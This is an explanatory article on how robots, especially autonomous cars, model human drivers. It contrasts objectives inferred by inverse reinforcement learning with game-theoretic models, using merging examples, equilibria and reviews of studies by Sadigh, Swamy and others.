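# Strategic models of humans versus learned objectives in human-robot interaction

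## Learning what a person wants and predicting how they respond

Human-robot interaction is the study of robots that work with or near people, such as cars on a shared road, arms that hand over tools, and prosthetic devices that share control of a limb. These robots have to plan around what people will do next. A robot can use physics to predict the motion of a rolling cart well, but people are harder to predict, partly because the robot can't see what they want and partly because they react to what it does. For example, a driver will often brake when a car starts to move into her lane, though she would have kept her speed on an empty road.

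Engineers have taken two approaches to the problem. In the first, the robot learns what the person wants. It observes their behaviour, infers an objective from it and plans with the result, assuming that it did not influence what it observed. The objective, also known as a reward function, scores outcomes, and the person is assumed to try to maximise that score. The second approach uses a strategic model, in which the person's choice depends on what the robot does or on what they expect it to do. Strategic models come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes also depend on other people's decisions.

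Strategic models and learned objectives involve separate design choices, so a robot can use both. A robot might learn a person's objective, learn only to forecast their movements, or learn nothing about them. Its planner might assume that the person ignores the robot, follows it, leads it, or settles into an equilibrium with it. Most combinations are possible, and engineers have built several.

### What the robot learns and what response it assumes

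In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) combined a learned objective with a strategic model in a car's controller. They estimated a driver's objective with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an objective from observed behaviour. The car then planned its actions assuming the driver would respond to its plan in whatever way best served that objective. The resulting manoeuvres, which nobody had programmed, included merging in front of a driver to slow them down, blocking two lanes to push them into a third, and reversing slightly at an intersection so that the driver would go first. On a poster about the work, Sadigh and colleagues contrast a car that merges ahead of a driver, because it predicts that the driver will brake, with one that treats the driver as a moving obstacle and merges behind.

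*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach, using a game without learning the drivers' objectives. It starts from a black-box predictor, a learned function that forecasts where each nearby car will go without assuming that its driver pursues an objective. The predictor gives every car a set of candidate trajectories with probabilities, without considering what the robot car is about to do. A game then corrects these forecasts. Each car in turn, including the robot car, shifts probability towards the candidates that score best given the other cars' current probabilities, and after a fixed number of rounds the probabilities approximate an equilibrium. Engineers specify the scores, which penalise collisions and near misses and reward progress and comfort. The planner also checks, for each car, whether the corrected or the original forecast fits the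 observed motion better, and relies less on the game where the original fits better.

A robot can also do without any model of the person. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compares a model-free robot, which learns its behaviour by trial and error, with a robot that uses a black-box network to forecast the person's plan and a robot that learns the weights in the person's reward function. The network and the reward model both take the robot's plan as an input, so either could represent a driver who brakes for a merging car. When both had been trained only on people driving alone, the network's forecasts barely changed with the robot's plan, and the robot using it let the other car pass. The reward model included a term for avoiding collisions, so it predicted some braking from the start.

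Forecasting what people will do and then planning the robot's actions is still the norm in driving, according to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025). He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, note that this approach keeps the predicted human actions fixed while the robot searches for its own, which reduces computation but ignores any effect of the robot on the person. The driving literature calls this scheme "human leader", which is confusing because a leader in game theory chooses by anticipating the other side's reaction, while the person in the forecast anticipates nothing.

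### Inferring an objective from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell, and essentially the same problem to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control, which is still the problem's name in control engineering.

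Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare learning a person's objective with imitation learning, which copies people's actions by fitting a rule from situations to actions, without assuming the actions were good. Such a rule is reliable near the situations in the data, while an objective carries over to new situations because the robot can work out what someone with that objective would do there. Their largest example is Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Travellers choosing a road hardly care what the recommender will do next, so ignoring the machine's influence probably does little harm in that case.

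People do not always take the best action, so the inference needs a model of error. The standard one is the noisily rational person:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The value of an action is the total reward the person can expect from taking it and acting optimally afterwards, usually with later rewards discounted. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) includes the case of a one-off choice, where the value is just the reward. The parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses well. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β approaches infinity, the probability of choosing the best action approaches one. With two options, the odds in favour of the better one are exp(β × the difference in value). To infer the person's objective, the robot starts with a set of candidate objectives, calculates how probable the observed actions would be under each, and updates its belief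 in each using Bayes' theorem.

The noise can be interpreted in more than one way. Rawat and Rust describe economic models in which people optimise perfectly and look erratic only because the observer lacks some of the information they act on. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists another interpretation, in which finding the best option takes energy. The formula is the same either way, but the difference matters for a robot because better sensors might remove the noise under the first interpretation but would not reduce it under the second.

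A harder problem is that many objectives fit the same behaviour, and Bajgar and colleagues note that this is true however many demonstrations there are. Adding a constant to the value of every action leaves the action probabilities unchanged, as does doubling every value while halving β. The ambiguity is worse for situations missing from the data. A recording of a person driving alone at a steady speed would look the same whether they were terrified of collisions or indifferent to them.

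The basic formula also leaves out the robot. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) describes inverse reinforcement learning as a method for a passive observer who analyses people acting in isolation. Her version includes the robot's plan, so the person's reward and the probability of each of their actions depend on what both the person and the robot do. She adds that people who know a robot is learning from them will behave differently and teach it. Assistance games build on this idea. In these games, the robot shares the person's reward without knowing what it is.

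### A merging game

A small example shows how much a robot's choice depends on the response it assumes. A robot car is trying to enter a lane in which a person is driving. The robot can merge or wait, and the person can yield or hold speed. The payoffs are invented, and each cell lists the robot's payoff before the person's.

| | Person yields | Person holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot merges** | 4, 2 | −20, −20 |
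| **Robot waits** | 0, 1 | 1, 4 |

Suppose the robot has learned from recordings of solo driving that people hold speed 90% of the time, and it uses that figure whether it merges or waits. Merging is then worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17.6. Waiting is worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the robot waits.

Now suppose the robot's planner assumes a best response, meaning that the person will choose whichever action is best for them given what the robot does. If the robot merges, the person gets 2 for yielding and −20 for holding speed, so they yield. If it waits, they get 4 for holding speed and 1 for yielding, so they hold speed. The robot therefore expects 4 from merging and 1 from waiting, and it merges.

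If the person would have made room, the robot with the solo-driving model has waited needlessly by its own payoffs, although the person gets 4 when the robot waits and only 2 when it merges. In traffic, the waiting can go on indefinitely. Dragan mentions cars that never merge onto a highway or that get stuck at four-way stops. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) connect this "frozen robot" problem to models that treat the person as acting in isolation. A safety monitor built on such a model blocks the merge because the model gives no reason to expect anyone to make space.

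The best-response robot has the opposite weakness. It collides when the person does not yield as expected. Suppose the person yields to a merge only with probability p, and still holds speed if the robot waits. Merging is worth 4p − 20(1 − p), or 24p − 20, and waiting is worth 1, so merging is better only when p exceeds 21/24, or 0.875. If one driver in eight fails to brake, merging is no better than waiting. The threshold rises as the robot's payoff for a crash gets worse. If that payoff were −1,000 instead of −20, p would have to exceed 0.997.

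The noisily rational model gives a value for p. When the robot merges, the person gets 2 points for yielding and −20 for not yielding. With that 22-point difference, they yield 75% of the time at β = 0.05 and 90% of the time at β = 0.1. Merging is therefore worth about −2 to the robot at β = 0.05 and 1.6 at β = 0.1. Waiting is worth between 0.5 and 0.6 at both values, because a person this noisy sometimes yields even when the robot is standing still. This small increase in β therefore changes the robot's better choice from waiting to merging.

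The way an engineer counts the options can also change the model's predictions and the robot's behavior. *LESS is More* (2020) gives the example of someone walking round an obstacle. With one path to the left and one equally good path to the right, the model gives each a probability of one half. Adding two more equally good paths on the right lowers the predicted probability of going left to a quarter, though nothing about the person has changed. In the merging game, splitting "yield" into three equally good braking profiles raises the predicted rate of yielding at β = 0.05 from 75% to 90%, so the robot now merges.

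The 90% figure from solo driving can also support merging. With no robot in the lane, the person chooses between 4 for holding speed and 1 for slowing down. Odds of nine to one in favour of holding imply exp(3β) = 9, so β is about 0.73. With that β, the odds that the person yields when the robot merges are roughly ten million to one. The robot has learned an objective and then used it inside a game, and the assumed response has changed the result from waiting to merging. This prediction is somewhat suspect, because it depends on the −20, which cannot have come from solo driving, and because a β fitted to a mild preference about speed may be a poor guide to how reliably people react to danger.

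### Equilibria and who goes first

The best-response robot assumed that it acts first and the person reacts, but often neither side clearly moves first. Game theory usually handles this case with the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. The merging game has two equilibria in which neither side randomises. In one, the robot merges and the person yields. The robot would drop from 4 to 0 by waiting, and the person from 2 to −20 by holding speed. In the other, the robot waits and the person holds speed. The robot would drop from 1 to −20 by merging, and the person from 4 to 1 by yielding. The robot does better in the first equilibrium and the person in the second.

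*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) makes an assumption that a planner needs here, that when several equilibria exist, both agents coordinate on the same one. Doing so is the problem of equilibrium selection, and nothing guarantees that a robot and a person will solve it on a road. If each follows the equilibrium it prefers, both go, and each loses 20. If each follows the one the other prefers, the robot waits while the person slows down for it, and they get 0 and 1.

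In a third equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with the robot merging 12% of the time and the person yielding 84% of the time. Neither side can gain by changing its own rate. The 84% is lower than the 87.5% threshold because the person now chooses at the same moment as the robot and sometimes yields to a robot that is waiting, which makes waiting worth less than 1. This equilibrium is poor because both sides defer in about 74% of encounters, they collide in about 2%, and the robot's average payoff is 0.16.

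Dragan gives further reasons for not having a robot solve the full game. The computation is intractable in realistic tasks, and people do not make everyday decisions that way. Her group tried assumptions that require less computation. Under one of them, the robot treats the person as a perfect collaborator with the same reward as its own (a common-payoff game), computes a joint plan for both, and recomputes it whenever the person departs from it. In an online study, 234 participants solved route-planning puzzles with a robot avatar, and the teams finished significantly faster when the robot replanned than when it kept to its original plan. A crude assumption about the person can therefore work well if the robot corrects it often and mistakes do little harm, but in the merging game a single mistake may carry a penalty of 20.

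A leader-follower model, also called a Stackelberg model after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, removes the ambiguity by fixing an order. The leader commits first, anticipating the follower's best response. If the robot leads, it merges and the person yields, whereas if the person leads, the robot waits and the person holds. But the two must then agree on who leads. In Tian and colleagues' method, the robot estimates the person's role from their recent driving. It calculates how probable that driving would be if the person were a noisily rational follower of the robot's plan, or a noisily rational leader who expects the robot to respond, and updates its beliefs about the role and β together. When neither role explains the driving, the robot shifts its belief towards low values of β, and its safety monitor goes back to guarding against anything the person could physically do.

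He and colleagues use a more timid follower, who picks the action with the best worst case. In the merging game, that person yields even to a robot that is waiting, because they might lose 20 by holding speed. They note that the two sides need not be one leader and one follower. With these payoffs, two such followers both yield, while two leaders crash.

Level-k, or limited-depth, reasoning drops the requirement that each side's expectations be correct. A level-0 agent acts as though it were alone, a level-1 agent best-responds to level 0, a level-2 agent best-responds to level 1, and so on. Swamy and colleagues explain that reasoning about what you think I think has no natural end, so some models cap it at one or two levels. In the merging game, a level-0 robot merges and a level-0 person holds speed. A level-1 robot therefore waits, and a level-1 person yields. A level-2 robot merges because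 it expects the person to yield, and a level-2 person holds speed because they expect the robot to wait. Two level-1 reasoners both defer and two level-2 reasoners collide, while a level-1 and a level-2 reasoner coordinate successfully. Extra depth therefore helps the robot only if the person's depth differs from its own in the right way, as when a level-2 robot meets a level-1 person.

In self-play, the robot trains with copies of itself and needs no explicit model of the other side. Rawat and Rust recount how chess programs came to exceed the best human players this way. In chess, one side's win is the other's loss, and a strategy that holds up against the strongest opponent also holds up against weaker ones. The merging game lacks that guarantee because it is general-sum, meaning that the two objectives are neither identical nor exactly opposed. Two copies could settle on either equilibrium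 during training. If they always let the merging car go first, the robot would do the same on a road where drivers may have the opposite habit.

### How people behave in such games

Some evidence suggests that pairs of people tend towards equilibria when they interact physically. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, turned the prisoner's dilemma into a movement task. In that game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated. Two people each pushed a handle towards a target against a simulated spring, and the sideways positions of both handles determined each spring's stiffness. All eight pairs tended strongly towards the equilibrium in which both defect and work harder than they need to. When one person played both sides, using two hands, the cooperative solution prevailed.

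That result is encouraging for equilibrium models, but it has limits. The participants learned over sets of 40 trials, whereas a driver usually meets a given merging car once. The prisoner's dilemma also has only one equilibrium, so the experiment could not test whether people settle on the same equilibrium when there are several. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic (2026)*, a survey, says many driving interactions have multiple equilibria, but calls the assumption of rationality a more serious weakness because real drivers can be distracted or confused and sometimes break the rules.

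Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a game much closer to merging. They observe that always yielding causes problems for a vehicle, because pedestrians soon learn to step out in front of it every time. Their vehicle played chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to give way and both do worst if neither does. It chose its speed at random according to the equilibrium probabilities, which always left some chance that it would not slow down. Twenty-seven pedestrians each made 20 crossings. The cumulative probability that a pedestrian had given way rose from around zero at 4 metres from the collision point to nearly one close to it, and the equilibrium model fitted this curve well.

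Soni and Fox also inferred the payoffs from the behaviour by assuming it was one side of an equilibrium, a procedure known as an inverse game. In the best fit, pedestrians treated a collision as a loss of 3 seconds, far less than anyone would assign to a real road accident. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second with a passenger ready to cut the power, and the participants who caused three emergency stops said they had been testing that passenger on purpose. Soni and Fox suggest that the pedestrians were largely protecting their personal space. A robot that used the 3-second figure on an ordinary street would expect people to be far bolder in front of moving cars than they are.

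## Merging in front of a human driver

A car joining a busy motorway often needs another driver to slow down and make a gap. In 2016, Sadigh and colleagues built one of the first controllers that planned for this, using a learned objective to predict the driver's best response.

### Planning through the driver's response

Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), sets out the method in full. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of five features covering the edges of the road, the middle of the lane, speed, heading and closeness to other cars. Sadigh designed the features by hand and used inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that made one person's recorded driving most probable. That person drove in a simulator among autonomous cars on fixed routes. The planner then used the same weights for everybody.

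In Sadigh's model, the human driver responds to the autonomous car without trying to influence it, and knows the car's plan in advance. Sadigh reasoned that people can extrapolate a car's movements over the short time a plan covers. Swamy and colleagues, who later used the same assumption, call it very strong because it effectively gives the driver direct knowledge of the car's plan.

Write u_R for the car's planned steering and acceleration over the next few time steps, u_H for the driver's, and x for the current positions and speeds. R_R and R_H are the total rewards of the car and the driver over those steps. The driver's response to a plan is

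u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

and the car looks for

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

The optimisation is nested because the car's problem contains the driver's. The planner works through it as follows:

1. It starts from a candidate plan for the car.
2. It solves the driver's problem for that plan, using the learned weights.
3. It scores the outcome with the car's own reward.
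4. It calculates how the score would change if the plan changed slightly, adjusts the plan to raise the score, and returns to step 2. It stops when small changes no longer help.
5. The car carries out only the first time step of the plan, observes what the driver did, and plans again.

The difficult part is step 4. A change in the plan affects the car's score directly, and it also affects it through the driver's reaction:

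dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The last factor is the rate at which the driver's best response shifts as the plan shifts. There is no explicit formula for the response, because it is the output of another optimisation. Sadigh's solution was implicit differentiation. At the driver's optimum, the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero, and it must stay zero when the car's plan changes. Differentiating that condition gives

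∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ [∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R]

Suppose a driver chooses her speed v to maximise −(v − 30)² − 4mv, where m is how many metres the robot car has moved into her lane. She likes to drive at 30 metres per second, but going fast bothers her more the further the car has moved in. Her second derivative with respect to speed is −2 and the cross derivative is −4, so the formula gives −2. Each metre the car moves in therefore lowers her speed by 2 metres per second, and the planner can use that figure to choose how far to move in. If the 4 were zero, her predicted speed would not depend on m, and the planner would not move the car over to slow her down.

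Because the planner improves its plan in small steps, it finds only a local optimum, meaning a plan that is better than any slight variation on it. Merging ahead and merging behind may both be local optima. If so, the one the planner finds depends on where the search began.

### How people reacted to the car

Sadigh tested the planner on ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals to control a car on a screen showing the road from above. In the control condition, the robot car's reward covered only safe and efficient driving. In the other condition, the reward also included a term for an effect on the person, such as a low speed. With that term, the robot merged in front of people to slow them down, and they drove significantly slower than in the control condition. It also got people to move left or right by occupying two lanes, and got more of them to cross an intersection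 first. People's reactions went in the intended direction, though they did not match those of a simulated driver who followed the model exactly.

These tests show that the planner could influence people's driving as intended. They are weaker evidence that it needed such an elaborate model, because the two cars had different goals, and a simple rule to cut in front might also have slowed people down. A more useful baseline is a car that treats the person as a moving obstacle and plans around them. Dragan reports that in a simulator study, the robot earned significantly more reward when it modelled the driver's response than when it used this baseline. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, likewise found the responsive planner more efficient.

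A higher reward for the robot isn't necessarily better for the driver, because the robot's objective didn't include the driver's convenience. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) adds a courtesy term to the car's reward, which makes the car leave more space when it merges in front of someone. The term also helps explain how people drive in NGSIM, a set of recordings of American traffic.

### Learning to merge with and without a model of the driver

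Sadigh's planner assumed that the driver maximises a reward, and it was given the features that the reward contained. Swamy and colleagues tested how much this built-in structure helped by comparing the planner with learners that had less of it. They replaced the human driver with a program so that they would know exactly how the driver made decisions.

The road has three lanes. The robot starts in the middle lane, ahead of a human-driven car that starts in either the middle or the left lane. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, so the robot has to move left. It does best by merging in front of the person, who brakes to make room. If it waits for the person to pass, it makes much less progress. The simulated person plans five steps ahead, knows the robot's plan, and weighs progress, smooth driving, lane position, staying on the road and distance from the robot.

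The structured learner, which Swamy and colleagues call the "theory of mind" model, assumed all of this correctly. It had to learn only the weights, which it did from recordings of the person reacting to a car that drove nearby at constant speed.

The black-box learners used a neural network to predict the person's movements from the recent history of both cars and the robot's plan. They all planned in the same way as the structured robot but were trained on different data. One used the same constant-speed recordings, which are "off-policy" because they did not come from the robot acting on its own current plans. An on-policy version alternated between training the network and driving with it, so it learned from its own encounters. An idealised version also received data from a robot that already drove optimally around this person. Nobody building a real robot would have that data, but this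 version shows what the network could have learned with perfect exploration.

The model-free robot used a standard trial-and-error algorithm called proximal policy optimisation.

The structured and black-box models all started with training on solo driving. After this training alone, the structured robot could already merge in front, and it improved with the recordings. The off-policy and on-policy black-box robots let the person pass and merged behind, even with more data. Swamy and colleagues write that the idealised black-box robot reached the structured robot's performance with about ten times as much data, but also that on average it still waited for the person to pass, so it probably did not fully match it. The model-free robot used several orders of magnitude more data and never caught up. Its task was harder than the others' because it had no model of how its own car moved and could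 not plan ahead while driving.

This first experiment was the best possible case for the structured model because all its assumptions were true. The failures of the black-box robots are therefore more informative than the structured model's performance.

### The robot that never tried to merge

The off-policy network's training data showed the person reacting only mildly to a car that drove steadily nearby, so the network could not extrapolate to the much stronger reaction in a merge. The structured model predicted that reaction because it recalculated the person's best response to whatever the robot was planning.

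A robot that plans with a learned predictor tends to steer into situations the predictor has not seen, and small errors can then build up. If the predictor's error rate is ε, the total error over T steps can grow in proportion to εT². The usual remedy is on-policy training, which collects new data while the robot drives and should fill in the missing situations.

Retraining on the robot's new data did not work here because the network started with no evidence that people yield. The planner therefore rated merging in front poorly, and the robot waited. Its new data showed only people driving on while it waited, so retraining did not change the network's forecast for a merge, and the robot waited again. The network could have become very accurate about the situations the robot encountered while remaining wrong about the one manoeuvre the robot never tried. The cautious robot in the merging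 game would have the same problem if it learned only from its own experience.

Pessimistic errors are much more likely to persist than optimistic ones. A robot that wrongly expects people to brake will attempt the merge and discover that they don't, though on a real road it might learn this by crashing.

Structure does not guarantee success either. Swamy and colleagues point out that their structured robot had an advantage because training on solo driving happened to leave a nonzero weight on avoiding collisions. With a different starting point and recordings that contained no influence, it would have behaved like the black-box robots, and collecting its own data might not have helped.

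They suggest either better exploration, which would require more data and sacrifice some reward, or adding recordings of people interacting with each other. Later planners have used recordings of city traffic, which can include drivers giving way to other drivers. A larger network alone would not solve the problem if its data still had no examples of drivers yielding to a merging car.

Sadigh's thesis had already tried a gentler way to explore. Her car kept a belief about whether the driver was attentive or distracted, with less weight on avoiding collisions for a distracted driver. It updated the belief with the noisily rational model. The car's reward became

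λ × (entropy of the belief now − entropy after seeing the reaction) + ordinary reward

where entropy measures uncertainty and λ sets how much the car values information. A belief split 50–50 has an entropy of 0.69, and one split 90–10 has an entropy of 0.33. A nudge that would move the belief from the first to the second would therefore earn 0.36λ, in addition to whatever it did for the car's progress.

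With this reward, the car edged into the next lane to test the driver's reaction. The model predicted that an attentive driver would slow down or speed up, while a distracted one would carry on. Eight people drove with the car, sometimes while playing a game on a phone. The car identified their state significantly more accurately when it probed than when it only watched, and it moved back into its lane when the driver was distracted. But Sadigh also reports that the car's ordinary reward was not enough to keep it safe, and that in some cases it came dangerously close to the other car or even hit it. Exploration in traffic needs a separate safety constraint, because the actions that reveal the most about a driver often rely on the driver reacting.

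### Simulated drivers who break the model

Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated person in eight ways to test what happens when the structured model's assumptions are wrong. They had tried seven of these changes in the first version of their paper, from January 2019, which some authors cite as Choudhury et al. That version used a different task, in which the robot started behind the person and had a strong incentive to get past. The best plan was to move slightly off centre and press forward so that the person made room. The on-policy black-box robot did learn to pass there. With around a hundred times as much data, it nearly matched the structured robot when the structured model was correct.

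The table lists the eight changes and shows which robot did better in the earlier task once both had plenty of data.

| Simulated driver | Difference from the model | Better robot in the earlier task |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Has blind spots, and sees other cars only within a double cone with a 45-degree angle | Structured |
| Lane prediction | Swerves out of a lane as soon as the robot angles towards it | Structured |
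| Myopic | Plans only one step ahead | Black box, after about 500 samples |
| Non-isotropic distance | Minds a car in front or behind more than one alongside | Black box, after about 900 samples |
| Bounded controls | Has half the usual limits on acceleration and turning | Structured |
| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in the blind spot | Structured |
| Panicking | Drives with the reduced limits, and stops at once if a car is less than two car lengths behind | Black box |
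| Aggressive | Tries to stay just in front of the robot | Not part of that task |

Some of the changes that the structured robot handled well had little effect on the task. The person's blind spot, for instance, barely mattered because a robot approaching from behind was almost never in it. When the person departed further from the model, the structured robot still did well with little data, but the black-box robot eventually learned reactions that the structured model could not represent. With the panicking driver, the black-box robot changed lanes and passed at full speed, while the structured robot barely got round the stopped car.

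On the road with trucks, the structured robot again did better at first with every driver. The black-box robot, now with idealised data where possible, eventually matched it in most cases but never did better. This was partly because the myopic, panicking and bounded-control drivers all went more slowly and were easier to merge in front of, so the structured robot's usual plan worked even better than before. The structured robot also tended to do better when Swamy and colleagues trained both robots on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones without retraining.

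### How a wrong prediction can give a better plan

The structured model overestimated how much the aggressive driver would slow down, yet the robot using it earned more reward than the black-box robot.

This happens because the robot plans only a short way ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting is worth 0. Merging in front of the aggressive driver is worth −3 over the next five steps, because the robot has to get uncomfortably close, and 10 after that, because the robot is then clear of the trucks. A planner that looks only five steps ahead and predicts the driver accurately calculates −3 for merging, so it waits. If it wrongly predicts that the driver will brake, it might calculate +1 instead. It then merges and gets 7 in total. The wrong prediction compensates for the short horizon, and a planner that looked further ahead would have merged with the accurate prediction.

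Swamy and colleagues caution that the two errors could just as easily compound each other on another road. They expect black-box models to perform better in general, given enough of the right data. The result is also a poor argument for optimistic models, because the study measured the robot's own reward in a simulator, and an optimistic model here expects an aggressive driver to brake.

In the earlier task, where the robot presses forward from behind, most wrong predictions still have the person moving out of its lane, so they lead to the right plan. Swamy and colleagues designed the road with trucks because a robot there has to correctly predict its influence on the person to do well. Their explanation does not quite fit all their results. They write that a black-box robot would perform very well from the start in a task like the earlier one, but the off-policy robot in the first version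 never learned to pass.

The on-policy black-box robot succeeded on one road and failed on the other, and neither test involved a real human driver. Swamy and colleagues say their work does not settle which type of model to use. They tested one kind of structured model on one task at a time, and their changes to the driver may not resemble how real people differ from the model. Their networks were also tiny by current standards, with three layers of 128 units, so the amounts of data they needed are now mainly of historical interest. But a robot with a network of any size can still get stuck never trying to merge.

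### The driver model in real traffic and over time

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, checked Sadigh's driver model against recorded highway driving. They first looked at whether the model chose the same manoeuvre as the person, such as changing lanes or following the car ahead, and only then at how it carried it out. The distance between the predicted and actual paths can be misleading as the only measure, because a predicted path that is slightly off to one side may run into a car in the next lane.

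The model predicted the right manoeuvre only 40% of the time, and it also carried out manoeuvres in ways that were inconsistent with human driving. The simulator tests were successful, but they put people in situations where the planner mostly needed to predict the direction of their reaction, such as braking for a car that had just cut in. Drivers on a highway have more choices. Siebinga and colleagues also note that people in a simulator with a view from above have little sense of risk or motion. They don't conclude that a car using the model would be unsafe, because they did not test a controller, and a controller can sometimes operate safely despite large prediction errors.

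In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) studied repeated encounters between people and the car, using a planner of the same type in a simulated highway, intersection and roundabout. The car treated each encounter as a new leader-follower game with itself as leader, and it was rewarded for slowing the person down without a collision. Each participant met the car 36 times. Forty-five took part online, choosing from a menu whether to yield or pass, and ten drove with a wheel and pedals.

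The car's influence faded over repeated encounters. By the last encounter, the online participants passed the car significantly more often than in the first, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at the start. The in-person drivers got significantly further along the road in all three settings. Sagheb and colleagues had made those drivers practise until they reached expert scores, so improved driving skill is unlikely to explain the change.

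This failure differs from the one Siebinga and colleagues found. The participants could see a score that rewarded progress and penalised collisions, and the car assumed that this score was their objective. Its model of their objective was therefore about as accurate as a robot's could be. The error was in assuming that they would always respond to the car in the same way. They may have worked out that the car was also trying to avoid a crash, which would give them a reason to hold their speed and let it yield. They lost only points in a crash, however, so people might take longer to try this on a real road.

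Sagheb and colleagues propose a model in which the person's strategy changes with the robot's behaviour, so the robot considers how merging now will affect later encounters. In a second driving study, with 20 participants, robots based on this idea kept their influence better than robots using existing methods.

### Persuading a driver to give way

He and colleagues' 2025 method for planning persuasive trajectories accounts for changes in a driver's role within a single encounter. A driver can start as a leader, who intends to go first, and become a follower when the autonomous car's movements suggest that it won't yield. They intend the method for on-ramps as well as junctions, but they tested it at a simulated intersection where the first car to reach a line has the right of way.

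The car plans five seconds ahead in two stages. During the first, it assumes that the driver keeps their current role, which it estimates from their movements. It assumes that at the end of that stage the driver judges from the car's movements whether the car is leading or following. If both seem to be leading, or both following, the driver switches roles with some probability. The driver has two possible roles in each stage, so there are four possible futures. The car chooses the plan with the best average result across them, considering only plans with at most a 2% chance of coming too close to the driver's car.

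In 1,000 runs with a robot car that simply played the leader-follower game, it never got through first when the driver began as leader. The persuasive planner got through first in 87.8% of such runs. He and colleagues also varied how well the planner knew the driver's readiness to switch:

| Driver's actual probability of switching | Planner's estimate | Runs in which the car went first |
|---|---|---|
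| 1.0 | 1.0 | 87.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 82.9% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 78.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 0% |

Overestimating the driver's flexibility did little harm, and no run included a collision or a breach of the safety distance. The car replans constantly, so it could probably still slow down when the driver did not give way. Underestimating that flexibility by five percentage points stopped the car from ever going first. He and colleagues link this sudden drop to the 2% safety limit. An estimate of 0.95 leaves a 5% chance that the driver will refuse to switch, which is above the limit, so the planner rejects plans that depend on persuading the driver.

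The estimate stayed fixed in these simulations. If the car had to learn it from experience, an estimate of 0.95 could trap it as in the merge in front of the trucks, because the car would stop trying to persuade drivers and would not find out that they always gave way. The simulated driver also followed the role-switching rule that the planner assumed, so only the probability was uncertain. The people in Sagheb and colleagues' study became less willing to yield as they got to know the car, so an estimate that was right on the first day might be too optimistic a few weeks later.

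## Changing lanes in dense traffic

In the merging game, one robot waited needlessly because it ignored how the driver would respond to it, and another risked a crash because it relied on that response. Planners for dense traffic have the same two weaknesses.

### Over-caution and the freezing robot

Most driving software first forecasts how the other cars will move. A planner then generates possible trajectories for its own car, discards those that would run into a forecast position, and picks the best of the rest. If the forecast is that a driver will stay close behind the car in front, the planner keeps using that forecast even when the robot car is already edging across the lane line.

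Suppose the gap in the next lane is 10 metres long and the robot car needs 8. If the planner allows for an error of half a metre at each end, 9 metres remain and the car can go. If it allows for 2 metres at each end, only 6 remain and the car can't go. A more accurate predictor would fix this by reducing the allowance needed. But if the gap is 7 metres long, the car can't fit even with a perfect forecast of where the other cars would go if it stayed in its lane. The driver behind could still open up the extra metre by easing off for a second.

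Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this problem in 2010 for robots moving through dense crowds. If a crowd is dense enough, a robot that forecasts each pedestrian separately finds every path blocked and stops. People get through the same crowd because they make room for one another. This "freezing robot" problem is now a standard criticism of predict-then-plan driving. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues write that such planners become too cautious or get stuck in dense merging, unprotected left turns and narrow passages.

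### Overconfidence in joint plans

A planner can avoid freezing by choosing the combination of everyone's motions with the best total score. The merging game from the first section shows what can go wrong. Adding the two payoffs in each cell gives 6 if the robot merges and the person yields, and 5 if the robot waits and the person holds speed. A joint planner therefore chooses merging for the robot and yielding for the person, although the person would do better if the robot waited. The calculation never uses the probability that the person will yield.

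In *Driving is a Game*, Distelzweig and colleagues argue that joint planners are overconfident because they assume central control or full compliance. In the doctoral thesis *Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (TU Delft, 2026), Peters adds that a single optimisation gives everyone the same objective, so it can't represent one driver nudging or blocking another.

Distelzweig and colleagues use a classification from a 2024 review by Hagedorn and colleagues, which sorts planners by the way information flows between forecast and plan:

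| Type | Order of forecast and plan | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human leader | The forecast comes first and the car plans around it | Waits for gaps that nobody opens |
| Robot leader | The car plans first and the forecast adapts to its plan | Expects others to give way |
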